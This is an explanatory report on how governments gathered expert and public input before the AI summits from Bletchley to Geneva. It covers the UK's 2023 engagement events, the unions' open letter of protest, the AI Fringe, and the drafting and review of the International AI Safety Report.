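# Expert and public consultation before AI summits: how governments gather outside input on AI safety, and whether it shapes their agendas

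## What is a pre-summit consultation, and what is it for?

In a pre-summit consultation, a host government, or someone acting for it, gathers outside views before an international summit on artificial intelligence (AI). It mostly consults researchers, companies and civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as unions, charities, rights groups and campaigns), and occasionally members of the public. They are asked what the summit should discuss, which risks deserve attention and what governments should promise one another.

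Governments have held four of these summits since November 2023, and Switzerland will host the fifth. The first, at Bletchley Park in England, dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* puts the limit on attendance at around 100 participants. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended the Paris summit, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an account from a Washington think tank. The subject had also changed from safety to "action", which in practice meant adoption and investment. Point Zero Forum's *From Bletchley to Geneva* credits Seoul with deepening the safety agenda and New Delhi with an ambition to democratise AI across 100 nations, though it is a blurb for a conference panel and so only a loose guide. Geneva's official theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according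 to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office.

| Place and date | Host | Official name | Approximate size | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | 100 people; 29 signatories | Risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea | AI Seoul Summit | 11 signatories | Safety, continued (Point Zero Forum's description) |
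| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France | AI Action Summit | Over 1,000 people; 61 signatories | Innovation and investment, culture, environment, inclusion |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | 100 nations (Point Zero Forum's description) | Wider access to AI (Point Zero Forum's description) |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | Still to come | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

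The signatories are the countries and regional blocs that put their names to the summit's declaration, as CSIS counts them.

### How a host prepares a summit

The host government decides what the summit is about before consultation begins. Before Bletchley, the UK government published five objectives: a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and a demonstration of the good that safe AI could do. It considered misinformation, bias and mass automation real problems, but thought they were better addressed by other international bodies and each country's domestic policy. The published scope had therefore already set these topics aside, although participants could still raise them at workshops and the government promised to cover them in its wider engagement.

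Switzerland also set its summit priorities before most of its planned consultations. In a press release of 12 August, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2026), the Swiss cabinet announced two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity and AI that people can trust. It also appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to coordinate the work, while federal departments handle the preparations. The government had already heard some outside views through a roundtable in April, and the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM) says the two priorities leave room for new developments.

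Next, officials from the host and other governments negotiate a text. This is slow, and even a sympathetic host may be unable to adopt a good suggestion, because other governments must be willing to sign the result. In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom were unwilling to sign. CSIS reports that the Americans reportedly disliked the references to multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, while a British spokesperson complained that the text had too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security.

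This report divides the work around a summit into two tracks. The decision track is the meetings and drafting in which governments settle the agenda, the declaration and any commitments. The engagement track is the roundtables, consultations and side events through which others get a hearing. Side events are meetings held around a summit but outside the sessions where governments negotiate. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) covers a speech in which Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, called for such a process, meaning one in which governments, firms, researchers and civil society all take part. The phrase doesn't specify which track they would take part in, and most disputes about these summits are about that question.

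The line between the tracks is firmer for some groups than for others. Before Bletchley, the Prime Minister's two representatives opened discussions with other countries and, in the same round of work, with leading frontier AI companies. Civil society groups got a roundtable with the technology secretary. Both were engagement in the broad sense, but a company in direct talks with the Prime Minister's representatives is much closer to the drafting than a charity at a roundtable. The distance was obvious in Paris, where around 100 side events ran over about ten days, some organised by the French government and others independently. CSIS noted that stakeholders outside industry and investment seemed to be holding a separate, very lively summit. Participants at several of those events actively discussed loss of human control over AI, while safety had almost disappeared from the official documents.

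### The instruments

The consultation methods used for AI summits come from older fields. *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms (2005)* described an international trend towards involving the public in the decisions of policy-setting bodies, with British examples from transport planning, the environment and health care. Six consultation methods recur around the summits.

| Instrument | What happens | Who chooses the participants | Usual record |
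|---|---|---|---|
| Invited roundtable | A few dozen people discuss the host's questions in one sitting | The host, or a partner acting for it | A summary, often under the Chatham House rule: people may use what they heard but not reveal who said it |
| Expert workshop | Specialists work through a defined, usually technical, question | The host, or a partner such as a national academy | A summary or report |
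| Open online consultation | The host publishes a call for views that anyone may answer | Nobody; respondents select themselves | Written answers, which the host may publish in full, in summary or not at all |
| Working group | A standing group prepares one theme of the summit over some months | The host | Papers or proposals addressed to the host |
| Accredited side event | An outside organisation runs a meeting that the host has approved | The organiser | Whatever the organiser publishes |
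| Independent fringe | Outside organisations meet around the summit without the host's approval | The organiser | Whatever the organiser publishes |

None of the six obliges the host to reply, though a host may choose to. The UK government promised that the results of its four partner workshops would "feed directly into the Summit planning" and that it would publish a summary of the engagement. A summary can show participants that their suggestions were recorded, but the government did not promise a reply explaining which ones it took up, or which it turned down and why.

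Real events often mix the types. On 1 April 2026 ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, held a roundtable in Zurich on what the Geneva summit should achieve. Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reports that the Swiss government invited the foundation to hold it, that around 40 people took part, and that two Swiss ambassadors moderated. Registration required the organiser's approval, according to GenAI Zürich's listing, *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap*. The organisers combined this invited roundtable with an open call for written submissions, and their report to the government draws on both, as Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026) explains. Readers of a combined report need to know which points came from the roundtable and which from the open call.

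Official approval of a pre-summit event gives its organisers a label and some publicity, but doesn't by itself bring anything said there into the negotiations. For example, C4DT, a digital trust centre at the Swiss technical university EPFL, will hold a full-day conference on 10 November 2026 about Switzerland's dependence on American and Chinese AI. C4DT's announcement, *AI Sovereignty* (2026), presents it as an official "Road to Geneva" event, approved as part of the pre-summit programme. Such events can also be worth holding for what they produce themselves. A preparatory paper from ICT4Peace (2026) separates official summit outcomes from "side-products", which outsiders could make and publish alongside them.

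Open calls avoid a hand-picked guest list, but the people who answer are those with the time, the knowledge and a stake in the subject. Evidence from other fields is old but fairly clear. Daniel Fiorino's 1989 article *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* reviewed American efforts to involve citizens in environmental policy. North Carolina's water planning programme had used seventeen methods of participation, from newsletters and slide shows to reviews of draft plans, yet over half of the participants represented organised interest groups, and participants as a whole were above average in socioeconomic status. A global online form about AI, which requires an internet connection and usually knowledge of a major language, seems unlikely to draw a more representative group.

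### Three reasons to ask

The usual case for consultation goes back to another article by Fiorino, from 1990, on environmental risk. Kiss (2014), in *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making*, reports his three arguments. The substantive argument is that participation leads to better decisions, because lay people's judgments of risk can be as sound as those of experts, and sometimes sounder, since experts have blind spots that come with their discipline. The instrumental argument is that effective participation makes a decision more legitimate and leads to better results. The normative argument is that rule by technical experts is incompatible with democratic ideals, so people have a claim to be heard whether or not hearing them improves anything.

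Sources use "legitimacy" differently. Kiss and a report from the US National Academies both place it under the instrumental argument. *Inserting the Public into Science (2005)* treats people's acceptance of a decision in practice as an instrumental question and democratic legitimacy as a normative one. The second approach is more useful for summits, because a declaration may win general approval even though the people it affects had no say in it, and a fair process may produce a text that everybody dislikes.

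Fiorino was writing about lay people, but most pre-summit consultation involves professionals. Thirty AI researchers at a workshop may well correct the host's civil servants, but they are likely to share blind spots with one another, so the substantive argument supports such a workshop only in part. The normative argument is even harder to satisfy. Kiss sets out the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's conditions for an ideal discussion, and the first is that everyone concerned has the same chance to open the discussion and raise questions. A host that publishes its objectives before the first roundtable has already failed to meet that condition. Habermas thought the ideal unreachable and meant it as a standard for judging real discussions, which is probably the fair way to use it here. An AI summit also has no obvious electorate, because its decisions might affect people in every country, including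 some not yet born.

A consultation can serve one purpose and fail another. Suppose a host wants its summit declaration to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents, and its draft gives companies 24 hours to file a full report. The host invites thirty safety engineers to a closed workshop, where they point out that after 24 hours most companies couldn't yet tell an attack from a software fault. Officials change the draft to ask for a quick first notice and a full report later. Nurses who work with AI systems every day never hear about the workshop, and when their union finds out, it denounces the declaration as a deal among engineers. The workshop led to a better decision, but it did nothing for the nurses' claim to be heard and made the declaration less widely accepted.

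Suppose the same host runs an open online consultation instead. Nine thousand people respond, including the nurses' union. The host publishes a polished summary, and the union welcomes the declaration. But the host's officials and other governments had agreed on the sentence about incidents before the consultation closed, and it still contains the unworkable deadline. The consultation has made the declaration more accepted without improving the decision. Whether it has honoured the nurses' right to be heard depends on whether a hearing counts when nobody listening could still change the text.

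Organisers rarely say why they are consulting, and they may not agree among themselves. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues interviewed professionals who run participation in environmental governance and found varying, potentially conflicting rationales. Instrumental and legalistic rationales dominated, the legalistic one being that the rules require participation.

### Why a summit is not like a law

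No law requires the host of an AI summit to consult anyone, so the legalistic rationale does not apply. A group that is left out can write an open letter, but it has no right to consultation that it could enforce in court. In environmental policy, by contrast, the US Federal Water Pollution Control Act of 1972 directed that public participation "shall be provided for, encouraged, and assisted" by the federal agency and the states. Around the same time, as Fiorino recounts, American courts widened the range of people who could challenge an agency's decision, so a group that officials had ignored could sue. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 put public participation in environmental decisions, and access to justice, into an international treaty.

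The outcome doesn't bind anyone either. A summit declaration is a political statement, and a government that dislikes it can decline to sign, as two did in Paris. There is also no permanent secretariat to keep the files and follow up between summits. Each host builds its own team, then hands over to the next host. The Swiss Federal Council said in a January press release, *AI Summit 2027* (2026), that it had worked closely with India on its plans and that the final decision on Geneva would come at the Delhi summit. The Swiss president made the announcement there, and Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028. Even the future of the series has been in doubt. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits. Rösti has said that Switzerland wants to establish "stable and effective processes for international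 dialogue", in the words of NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), which suggests that the next host doesn't think the present processes are stable enough.

This informality has some advantages. Fiorino thought the American legal approach had encouraged confrontation and replaced joint problem-solving with litigation. He also described how quickly legal promises of participation could lose their force, as they did after 1981, when the Reagan administration cut the resources and dismantled the programmes. A host that isn't bound by a statute or at risk of a lawsuit can talk to people early and frankly, and can change its mind without admitting a legal error.

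Groups with nothing to bargain with are at a disadvantage. In Fiorino's account, officials granted real influence reluctantly, and to interests "with the capacity to obstruct decisions later". At an AI summit, the companies come closest to having that capacity, because no host can announce a voluntary commitment that they refuse to make. Several of them signed safety commitments at Seoul. Campaign groups rely mainly on publicity. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the Paris declaration, arguing that it was vague and unambitious. Sixty-one countries and blocs signed it. The British government refused, for a stated reason that partly resembled the institute's, but this is not evidence that the institute persuaded it.

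## How did the UK gather views before Bletchley, and who said they were left out?

In a guidance page summarising the engagement, part of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials confirm that the five objectives for Bletchley came first. They welcomed contributions from people and organisations "following the publication of these objectives".

In its announcement of 4 September, the UK government described the summit's objectives as building on "initial stakeholder consultation and evidence-gathering". The only such meeting it mentioned was a roundtable with civil society groups that Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had hosted the week before. A meeting so close to publication might have changed some wording, but it is unlikely to have determined the summit's subject. Somebody outside government presumably influenced the objectives earlier, but the announcement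 doesn't name them.

Most outsiders had to wait to learn how they would be involved. The industry's trade association, techUK, wrote in *Government reveals AI Safety Summit Ambitions* that details of the engagement with business, academia and civil society were "yet to be confirmed". On 19 September a ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), still mentioned only countries and "a number of frontier AI organisations" as parties to the formal engagement. Later that month, the government announced four official events for everyone else and called the whole exercise the "Road to the Summit".

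| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around the end of August | Donelan hosts civil society groups |
| 4 September | The government publishes the five objectives and opens talks with countries and frontier AI companies |
| 25 September | The government publishes its introduction to the summit, with the four partner events |
| 2 October | Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's two representatives, answers questions on X |
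| 11 October | Alan Turing Institute event |
| 12 October | British Academy roundtable |
| 16 October | The government publishes the summit programme; Donelan answers questions on LinkedIn |
| 17 October | techUK roundtable |
| 25 October | Royal Society event; the government publishes a discussion paper on frontier risks |
| 30 October | More than 100 organisations and individuals publish an open letter of protest |
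| 31 October | The government last updates its summary of the engagement and its list of attendees |
| 1–2 November | The summit |

Two of the four partner events took place after the agenda was published. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme of 16 October set out eight roundtable topics for the first day. techUK's members met officials the next morning, and the Royal Society's scientists met them nine days later. On 19 October, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak was pressing other nations to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The scientists met officials too late to shape the programme, but they could still affect briefing papers and perhaps what delegates said at the summit.

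The government prepared for the summit in a hurry. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, Clifford said on the first day that it was "remarkable" to have done so much in ten weeks. The short timetable excuses some of the sequencing, but it doesn't explain why the government advertised a workshop a week before the summit as a contribution to planning it.

The summit's scope widened during planning. In September the government thought misinformation and bias belonged in other forums. In October it gave one of the programme's four roundtables on risk to the effects of frontier AI on society, including election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality. In PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, said that a proposal "very much about existential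 risk and biosecurity" had broadened in response to reactions the government heard over the summer. If he is right about the timing, much of the useful feedback arrived before the official events began.

### Who the government heard from

The government counted 24 events, most with a minister present, and hundreds of participants. In September it had four official partners: the Royal Society, the national academy for the sciences; the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences; the Alan Turing Institute, which does research on AI and data science; and techUK. By the end of October it also counted the Founders Forum, a network of entrepreneurs, and BSI, the British Standards Institution, as partners. Officials held further roundtables for chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks.

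No union, consumer body or rights group was a partner. Some such groups were heard at Donelan's roundtable and perhaps elsewhere, since the UK government says that ministers also met charities and community groups. But its summary doesn't list the 24 events or give attendance figures, so a reader can't tell how many of the hundreds of participants came from, say, software companies and how many from charities.

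Companies had good access. techUK and the technology department held their two-hour roundtable in person and online, and members could tell officials directly what a good summit would look like. So many wanted to come that techUK stopped taking expressions of interest. In its *Call for case studies ahead of the Global AI Safety Summit*, techUK also asked firms for written examples of industry managing AI risks effectively and of AI already doing some good, and promised to pass the best to officials. Because the call was for success stories, a company with a failure to report would have had no obvious place to submit it.

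*AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023) gives an inside account of the Royal Society's event. Gina Neff, a professor who studies how digital technology affects workplaces, sat with the AI minister, the head of the national research funding agency and a Cambridge professor, trying to imagine the risks that AI could pose to science. Elsewhere at the Royal Society that day, graduate students tested whether language models' safeguards would stop the models from producing disinformation about climate change and Covid-19. In the same diary entry, Neff wrote that employers and workers were already facing AI safety problems. So someone close to the official process was raising concerns about work, although studying workers did not give her a mandate to speak for them.

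At other events, ministers had an audience to address. BSI held one called "AI for All" in Milton Keynes, near Bletchley. Its press release, *Minister calls for more collaboration to accelerate AI adoption*, leads with the technology minister Paul Scully's message to the guests. BSI also had a finding to share with him from its own poll, in which over three fifths of Britons wanted international guidelines for the safe use of AI. Counting the events ministers attended doesn't show how much they listened.

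The partner events were for what the government called "domestic voices", but British diplomats also held some meetings abroad. According to the UK government's *PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador*, the embassy in the Philippines brought together people from business, universities and government on 17 October, and Neff went to a gathering at the ambassador's residence in Dublin where British and Irish experts discussed the summit's objectives. The London summary doesn't mention either meeting.

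Members of the public could take part through the two question sessions on social media. In its introduction, the UK government promised that people anywhere in the world could ask questions and share their views directly. The summary mentions the online participants but attributes no views to them. The government also pointed to the consultation on its AI regulation white paper, but that was about domestic rules.

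### The British Academy's roundtable

Most of the 24 meetings left little public trace, but the British Academy published a two-page note on its meeting. *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023) describes a private discussion between officials and invited experts from the social sciences, humanities and arts, but doesn't name the participants or say how many there were. According to the note, the government wanted wider engagement because the summit would deal with frontier AI and "other important issues" needed discussing as well. The experts had therefore been invited to discuss topics the summit would mostly leave out, and they spent part of the meeting questioning the decision to leave those topics out.

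They argued that policymakers should attend to near-term and medium-term risks as well as long-term ones, partly because of public opinion. If the government focused public attention on speculative dangers, people might conclude that nobody was dealing with the present ones and become more afraid of AI altogether. The summit's framing could therefore undermine the government's own aim of getting the public to trust and adopt AI.

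They thought Britain was unlikely to lead in AI innovation and couldn't control how others deployed the technology, but that it might lead in responsibility and safety.

Regulation took up the most space. The experts pointed out that the Online Harms Bill had taken several years, and that regulators would need in-house expertise and the power to step in quickly. They didn't think one set of rules could suit every use of AI. Training a large language model takes so much computing power that only certain companies could do it. Regulators would therefore have to deal with monopolies or oligopolies, many of them based abroad. The experts also said public bodies would need enough expertise to buy AI systems sensibly.

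The note also calls for steady public engagement to find out which benefits people want from AI, such as better social housing and food systems. It cites genetically modified organisms as a warning, because poor engagement over them had produced a backlash. On work, the experts were most worried about the creative industries and their copyright. They also wanted time and money for social scientists to study the effects of AI as they appeared. Social scientists could be expected to ask for this, but they may well have been right.

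The note is a good record of the arguments, but it includes no disagreements and no reply from the officials present.

### What officials wrote down

The government's summary covers all the events together, and much of it was favourable to the government. Participants "broadly agreed" with the frontier risks on the summit's agenda. Businesses thought the UK was already a leader in safe deployment. There was also support for the government's policy of regulating outcomes rather than particular technologies.

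Participants also raised many issues that had little to do with frontier AI, including deepfakes and disinformation, online fraud, autonomous weapons, and bias that leads to discrimination. They reported fears about jobs, particularly in the creative industries. Some argued for open-source AI, and others wanted clearer rules on the use of data, with protection for privacy and intellectual property. The government had set aside several of these topics in September, so officials didn't limit the record to topics on the agenda.

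Officials did attach a large disclaimer to the summary, warning that any point in it might come from several participants or from only one. They cautioned against reading it as a majority view or a consensus, because organisers had not tried to find out whether participants shared a position, and nobody had to give evidence for a claim. This is honest and probably the right way to report two dozen unconnected meetings, but it makes "broadly agreed" hard to interpret. If no one tested for agreement, officials were relying on their impression of the room, which favoured the agenda they had already published.

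The British Academy published its own note on one event, so that event can be checked against the summary. The summary keeps the general point about near-term risks but omits the criticism that the focus on long-term dangers might itself damage public confidence. It does mention public fear, but the remedy it gives is for the government to say more about the benefits of AI.

The treatment of monopoly power changed in a similar way. The Academy's experts had treated it as something regulation must deal with, but in the summary it gets half a sentence, at the end of a point about red lines. The summary says more about large companies in a different argument, that complicated rules and compliance costs would favour tech giants over start-ups, which is a reason to regulate lightly. Officials may have been reporting another meeting, perhaps one that more founders attended, but it is impossible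 to know because they didn't say which point came from which event.

The summary ends with "next steps", in which officials wrote that the government had already sought to address some of the key issues. They then described work that was under way: the summit itself, the Frontier AI Taskforce (a government research team) and the new AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models. The institute was to look at bias and disinformation as well as cyber and biological risks, which partly addressed the concerns of those who had raised social harms. Officials listed no next step on jobs or monopoly power, and they didn't point to anything they had changed because a participant asked for it. The closest candidate is a call for a synthesis of the world's evidence on AI risk, which resembles the scientific report launched at Bletchley, but the resemblance doesn't show which came first.

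The government claimed more for the exercise after the summit than before it. In the summary, published before the summit opened, officials said that the views had "helped shape the conversation" on AI safety. In a statement to MPs on 9 November, published as the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the technology department said that the engagement had let a range of voices be heard "in shaping the key policy decisions", but didn't say which decisions.

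### The open letter

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the event a missed opportunity. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated the letter with Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI.

The signatories included the main American, European and international union confederations, and human rights organisations such as Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International. Mozilla, the American research group AI Now Institute and some recent government advisers also signed. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* names Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the UK's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who was interim chair of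 the advisory board of the government's data ethics centre until the government quietly disbanded the board that September.

The short letter combines several complaints. It says that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". It says the agenda focused too much on remote existential risks when people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. It also objects that the companies building frontier systems were now trying to shape the rules for those systems. Any of these complaints could be true without the others, so each needs its own answer.

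The government replied that a useful discussion had to be small, with about 100 people. Around 150 came, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), weakens the letter's case in some places and strengthens it in others. By a simple count, it has 46 entries under academia and civil society, against about 40 companies and related organisations. The 46 include determined critics of the industry, such as the Algorithmic Justice League. Mozilla's foundation and the AI Now Institute were also on the list, so the government had invited two of the letter's signatories.

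But more than half of the 46 are universities, academies or research institutes, and the government listed its own research funding agency, ARIA, under this heading. The list does not include any trade unions, Amnesty, or any of the three organisations that coordinated the letter. The published evidence supports the claim by Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, that unions had been "denied proper representation".

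A limit of 100 places explains why most organisations did not attend, but a host with room for about 40 companies could have included a union confederation. A better defence would be that jobs were outside the summit's scope, so unions had less to contribute than experts on biological weapons or model testing. But that makes the guest list depend on the choice of subject, which the signatories also disputed.

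Sunak defended the summit's choice of subject in a speech on 26 October. In the passage Computer Weekly quotes, he said existential risk was not something for people to lose sleep over yet, but the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it came true. He also wanted the summit to agree the first international statement on the nature of these risks. The letter called the risks remote and speculative, but didn't really address how severe they could be. It claimed that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. That claim might hold for rules on who is liable when an AI system causes damage, for example, but it is harder to see how it would apply to an AI-assisted biological attack.

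Others shared the signatories' view on this point. PoliticsHome cited a report by the advisory firm Global Counsel, which found that political, business and academic figures were highly critical of the focus on frontier AI. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, was also concerned that this focus would distract from bias and misinformation in the UK.

The letter was slightly out of date in one respect, because the programme already included a roundtable on social risks by the time it appeared. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who chaired that session, reported in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries, 1 November* that frontier AI posed an existential threat to democracy, civil rights and equality. The chair's summary of the whole event also records that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks.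 Still, this was one roundtable of eight, and the programme's description of each session doesn't mention the letter's first example of harm, being sacked by an algorithm.

Critics had suspected corporate influence over the summit since the autumn. Tech Monitor reported that the government had set up the partner events to combat fears that Big Tech's interests would shape the agenda. Critics saw evidence of that influence in the summit's official term, "frontier AI". Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* notes that the term echoes the name of the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers had set up to police themselves. In the AI Now Institute's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, Amba Kak, who runs the institute, spoke of "complete industry capture" of the conversation. She feared that any regulation written in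 that atmosphere would entrench the largest firms.

A shared term is weak evidence of capture, since the government needed some name for the most advanced models. The order of the meetings is stronger evidence, because frontier companies were in talks with the Prime Minister's representatives from the first week of September, before most other groups knew how they would take part. But the government also encouraged the companies to publish their safety policies, and seven did so on 27 October. At the summit, the participating companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and several participants argued that voluntary commitments would eventually have to become law. If capture had been "complete", the summit would probably have been more comfortable for the companies, though they did leave without any binding rules.

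A start-up investor also complained to The Next Web (2023) that a focus on big tech shut out much of the start-up community. This was a bit unfair, because the attendee list included plenty of small AI firms and the government had held a roundtable for venture capitalists.

Some protesters went further than the letter. A coalition led by The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation, put on a rival "People's AI Summit". In The Citizens' *Nov 1 AI Summit Statement* (2023), the coalition said the fox was guarding the hen house, referring to Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister, who was coming to represent Meta. Amnesty International's *UK Artificial Intelligence Summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) is milder. Its spokeswoman wanted the summit to set the right example and not be led by "speculative discourses".

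### The four academies

After the summit, the UK's four national academies (the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Academy of Medical Sciences) issued a response, which the British Academy published as *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. They welcomed the progress made at Bletchley and offered experts to help future summits look out for risks. They took existential risk seriously as a longer-term concern, but insisted that near-term risks "must be addressed" because these could erode trust and put people off useful technology.

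Two of the four academies had been official partners before the summit and had places at it, so being left out cannot explain their view. The academies shared the letter's concern for present harms but not its hostility to the event. They also wrote that the public should have a meaningful part in these discussions "from the outset". They did not mention that the UK had published its objectives a month before the first public question session.

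### The AI Fringe

The AI Fringe, a series of events in London and elsewhere in the UK, ran alongside the official programme. The British Academy, a partner, described it as separate from the summit and said its purpose was to bring a broad and diverse range of voices into the conversation. BSI, another partner, called it independent. Neither description named its organisers or funders. That omission matters because an event can be independent of the government and still be funded by AI companies.

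The Fringe was not fully separate from government either. BSI held its Milton Keynes event, where the minister spoke, in partnership with the technology department and the Fringe. A single meeting could therefore be part of both the official engagement and the independent programme.

On 30 October, the day the open letter came out, the British Academy and University College London hosted a Fringe panel on AI and good work, a subject the summit's programme had barely touched. The event was free and open to anyone, unlike the Academy's private roundtable eighteen days earlier. The panellists came from a research institute on the future of work, the Publishers Association, the accounting firm PwC and a law firm, and again there was no union speaker.

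Nothing said at the Fringe could have changed the summit's programme, which was already two weeks old. The government was about to finish its summary, and it had not promised to report on the Fringe, as it had promised to do for the partner workshops. But the Fringe could reach people who were going to Bletchley. The British Academy was hosting a debate in London about work on the Monday and had a place at the summit on the Wednesday. Journalists could attend the Fringe but not the summit's roundtables. The People's Panel on AI, a small experiment in deliberation by ordinary citizens, also took place at the Fringe.

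The unions spoke on 31 October at another meeting, the AI and Society Forum at the Wellcome Collection in London. According to Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, all three coordinators of the open letter were due to speak. Computer Weekly reported that Mary Towers of the TUC told the audience employers were using AI to recruit, direct and assess staff. She said workers found such decisions hard to challenge, and the systems could push the pace of work to unsustainable levels. She proposed collective agreements between unions and employers as the remedy, because the parties can adapt them quickly to a particular workplace.

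Abeba Birhane, an adviser to the Mozilla Foundation, described her audits of training data, which had found that the proportion of hateful content rose as datasets grew. Many developers had assumed that the good material in a bigger dataset would balance out the bad. Her evidence about the effects of scaling up models would have suited the summit's roundtable on that subject. Birhane also thought that talk of extinction was a smokescreen for developers who wanted to avoid responsibility.

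After the summit, some people on the official side came to accept part of the complaint. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, was among those who told Computer Weekly that they wanted a greater trade union presence at future summits.

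## What do commissioned scientific reports and expert workshops add?

Academics could also contribute to the summits as authors. A biologist who warns a minister at a roundtable that AI might help amateurs make pathogens relies on an official to record her point correctly. In the UK's summary of its 24 events, it would have appeared without her name or any evidence. If she helps write the briefing, she can cite the studies, answer reviewers and put her name to the result. Around a hundred experts have had this opportunity through the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on general-purpose AI (AI that can do many kinds of tasks). An edition has come out before every summit since Bletchley.

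### Making the International AI Safety Report

The UK commissioned the report on the second day of the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the summit's chair announced that the countries present would support an independent review of frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal. The review would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. The UK wanted it finished before the next summit and promised to provide the secretariat.

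The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the working rules in February 2024. The chair decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. Each government that was at Bletchley nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, as does the UN. The panel meets at least twice during each report to comment on drafts, and the secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits. The chair has the final say on all content, including the wording, and decides when the panel can't agree. Members who still object to the near-final version can have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

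Outside reviewers now have a larger role. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of review. Subject specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers and representatives of companies and civil society read a consolidated draft. The writers use the comments "where appropriate". This is fairly loose peer review, since the 2024 rules don't require the writers to publish the comments or their replies. The rules also allow sources that haven't been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for it. Readers who doubt a claim can still look up the study behind it.

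| Edition | Experts | Who nominated the panel | Ministers who wrote forewords | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | UK; South Korea | Seoul |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | France and the UK, jointly | Paris |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Over 100 | Over 30 countries and international organisations | UK; India | New Delhi |

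A yearly report goes out of date quickly. The text of the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. In a last-minute note, Bengio admitted that he had until recently thought this out of reach, and told readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the text was written. The team published a short update on capabilities, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in October 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published another, on safeguards and risk management, in November.

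### Who gets to write and review

The chair has a lot of power, and Bengio has well-known views. In the lecture slides *2025 AI Safety Report* (Knott, 2025), the New Zealand academic Ali Knott describes him as "vocal on the importance of AI safety". The rules do not provide for an open call for authors, so a researcher who thinks the whole safety agenda is misconceived depends on an invitation from Bengio. He has invited some sceptics, including Arvind Narayanan as an adviser and Sayash Kapoor as a writer, both known for challenging inflated claims about AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu is also a senior adviser.

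The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) goes too far in claiming that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Its panel included officials from the US Commerce Department, the European AI Office and the Turkish industry ministry, and its industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. There was little point in asking for their comments if those comments could not influence the report. The defensible claim is that none of these officials or companies could insist on a change.

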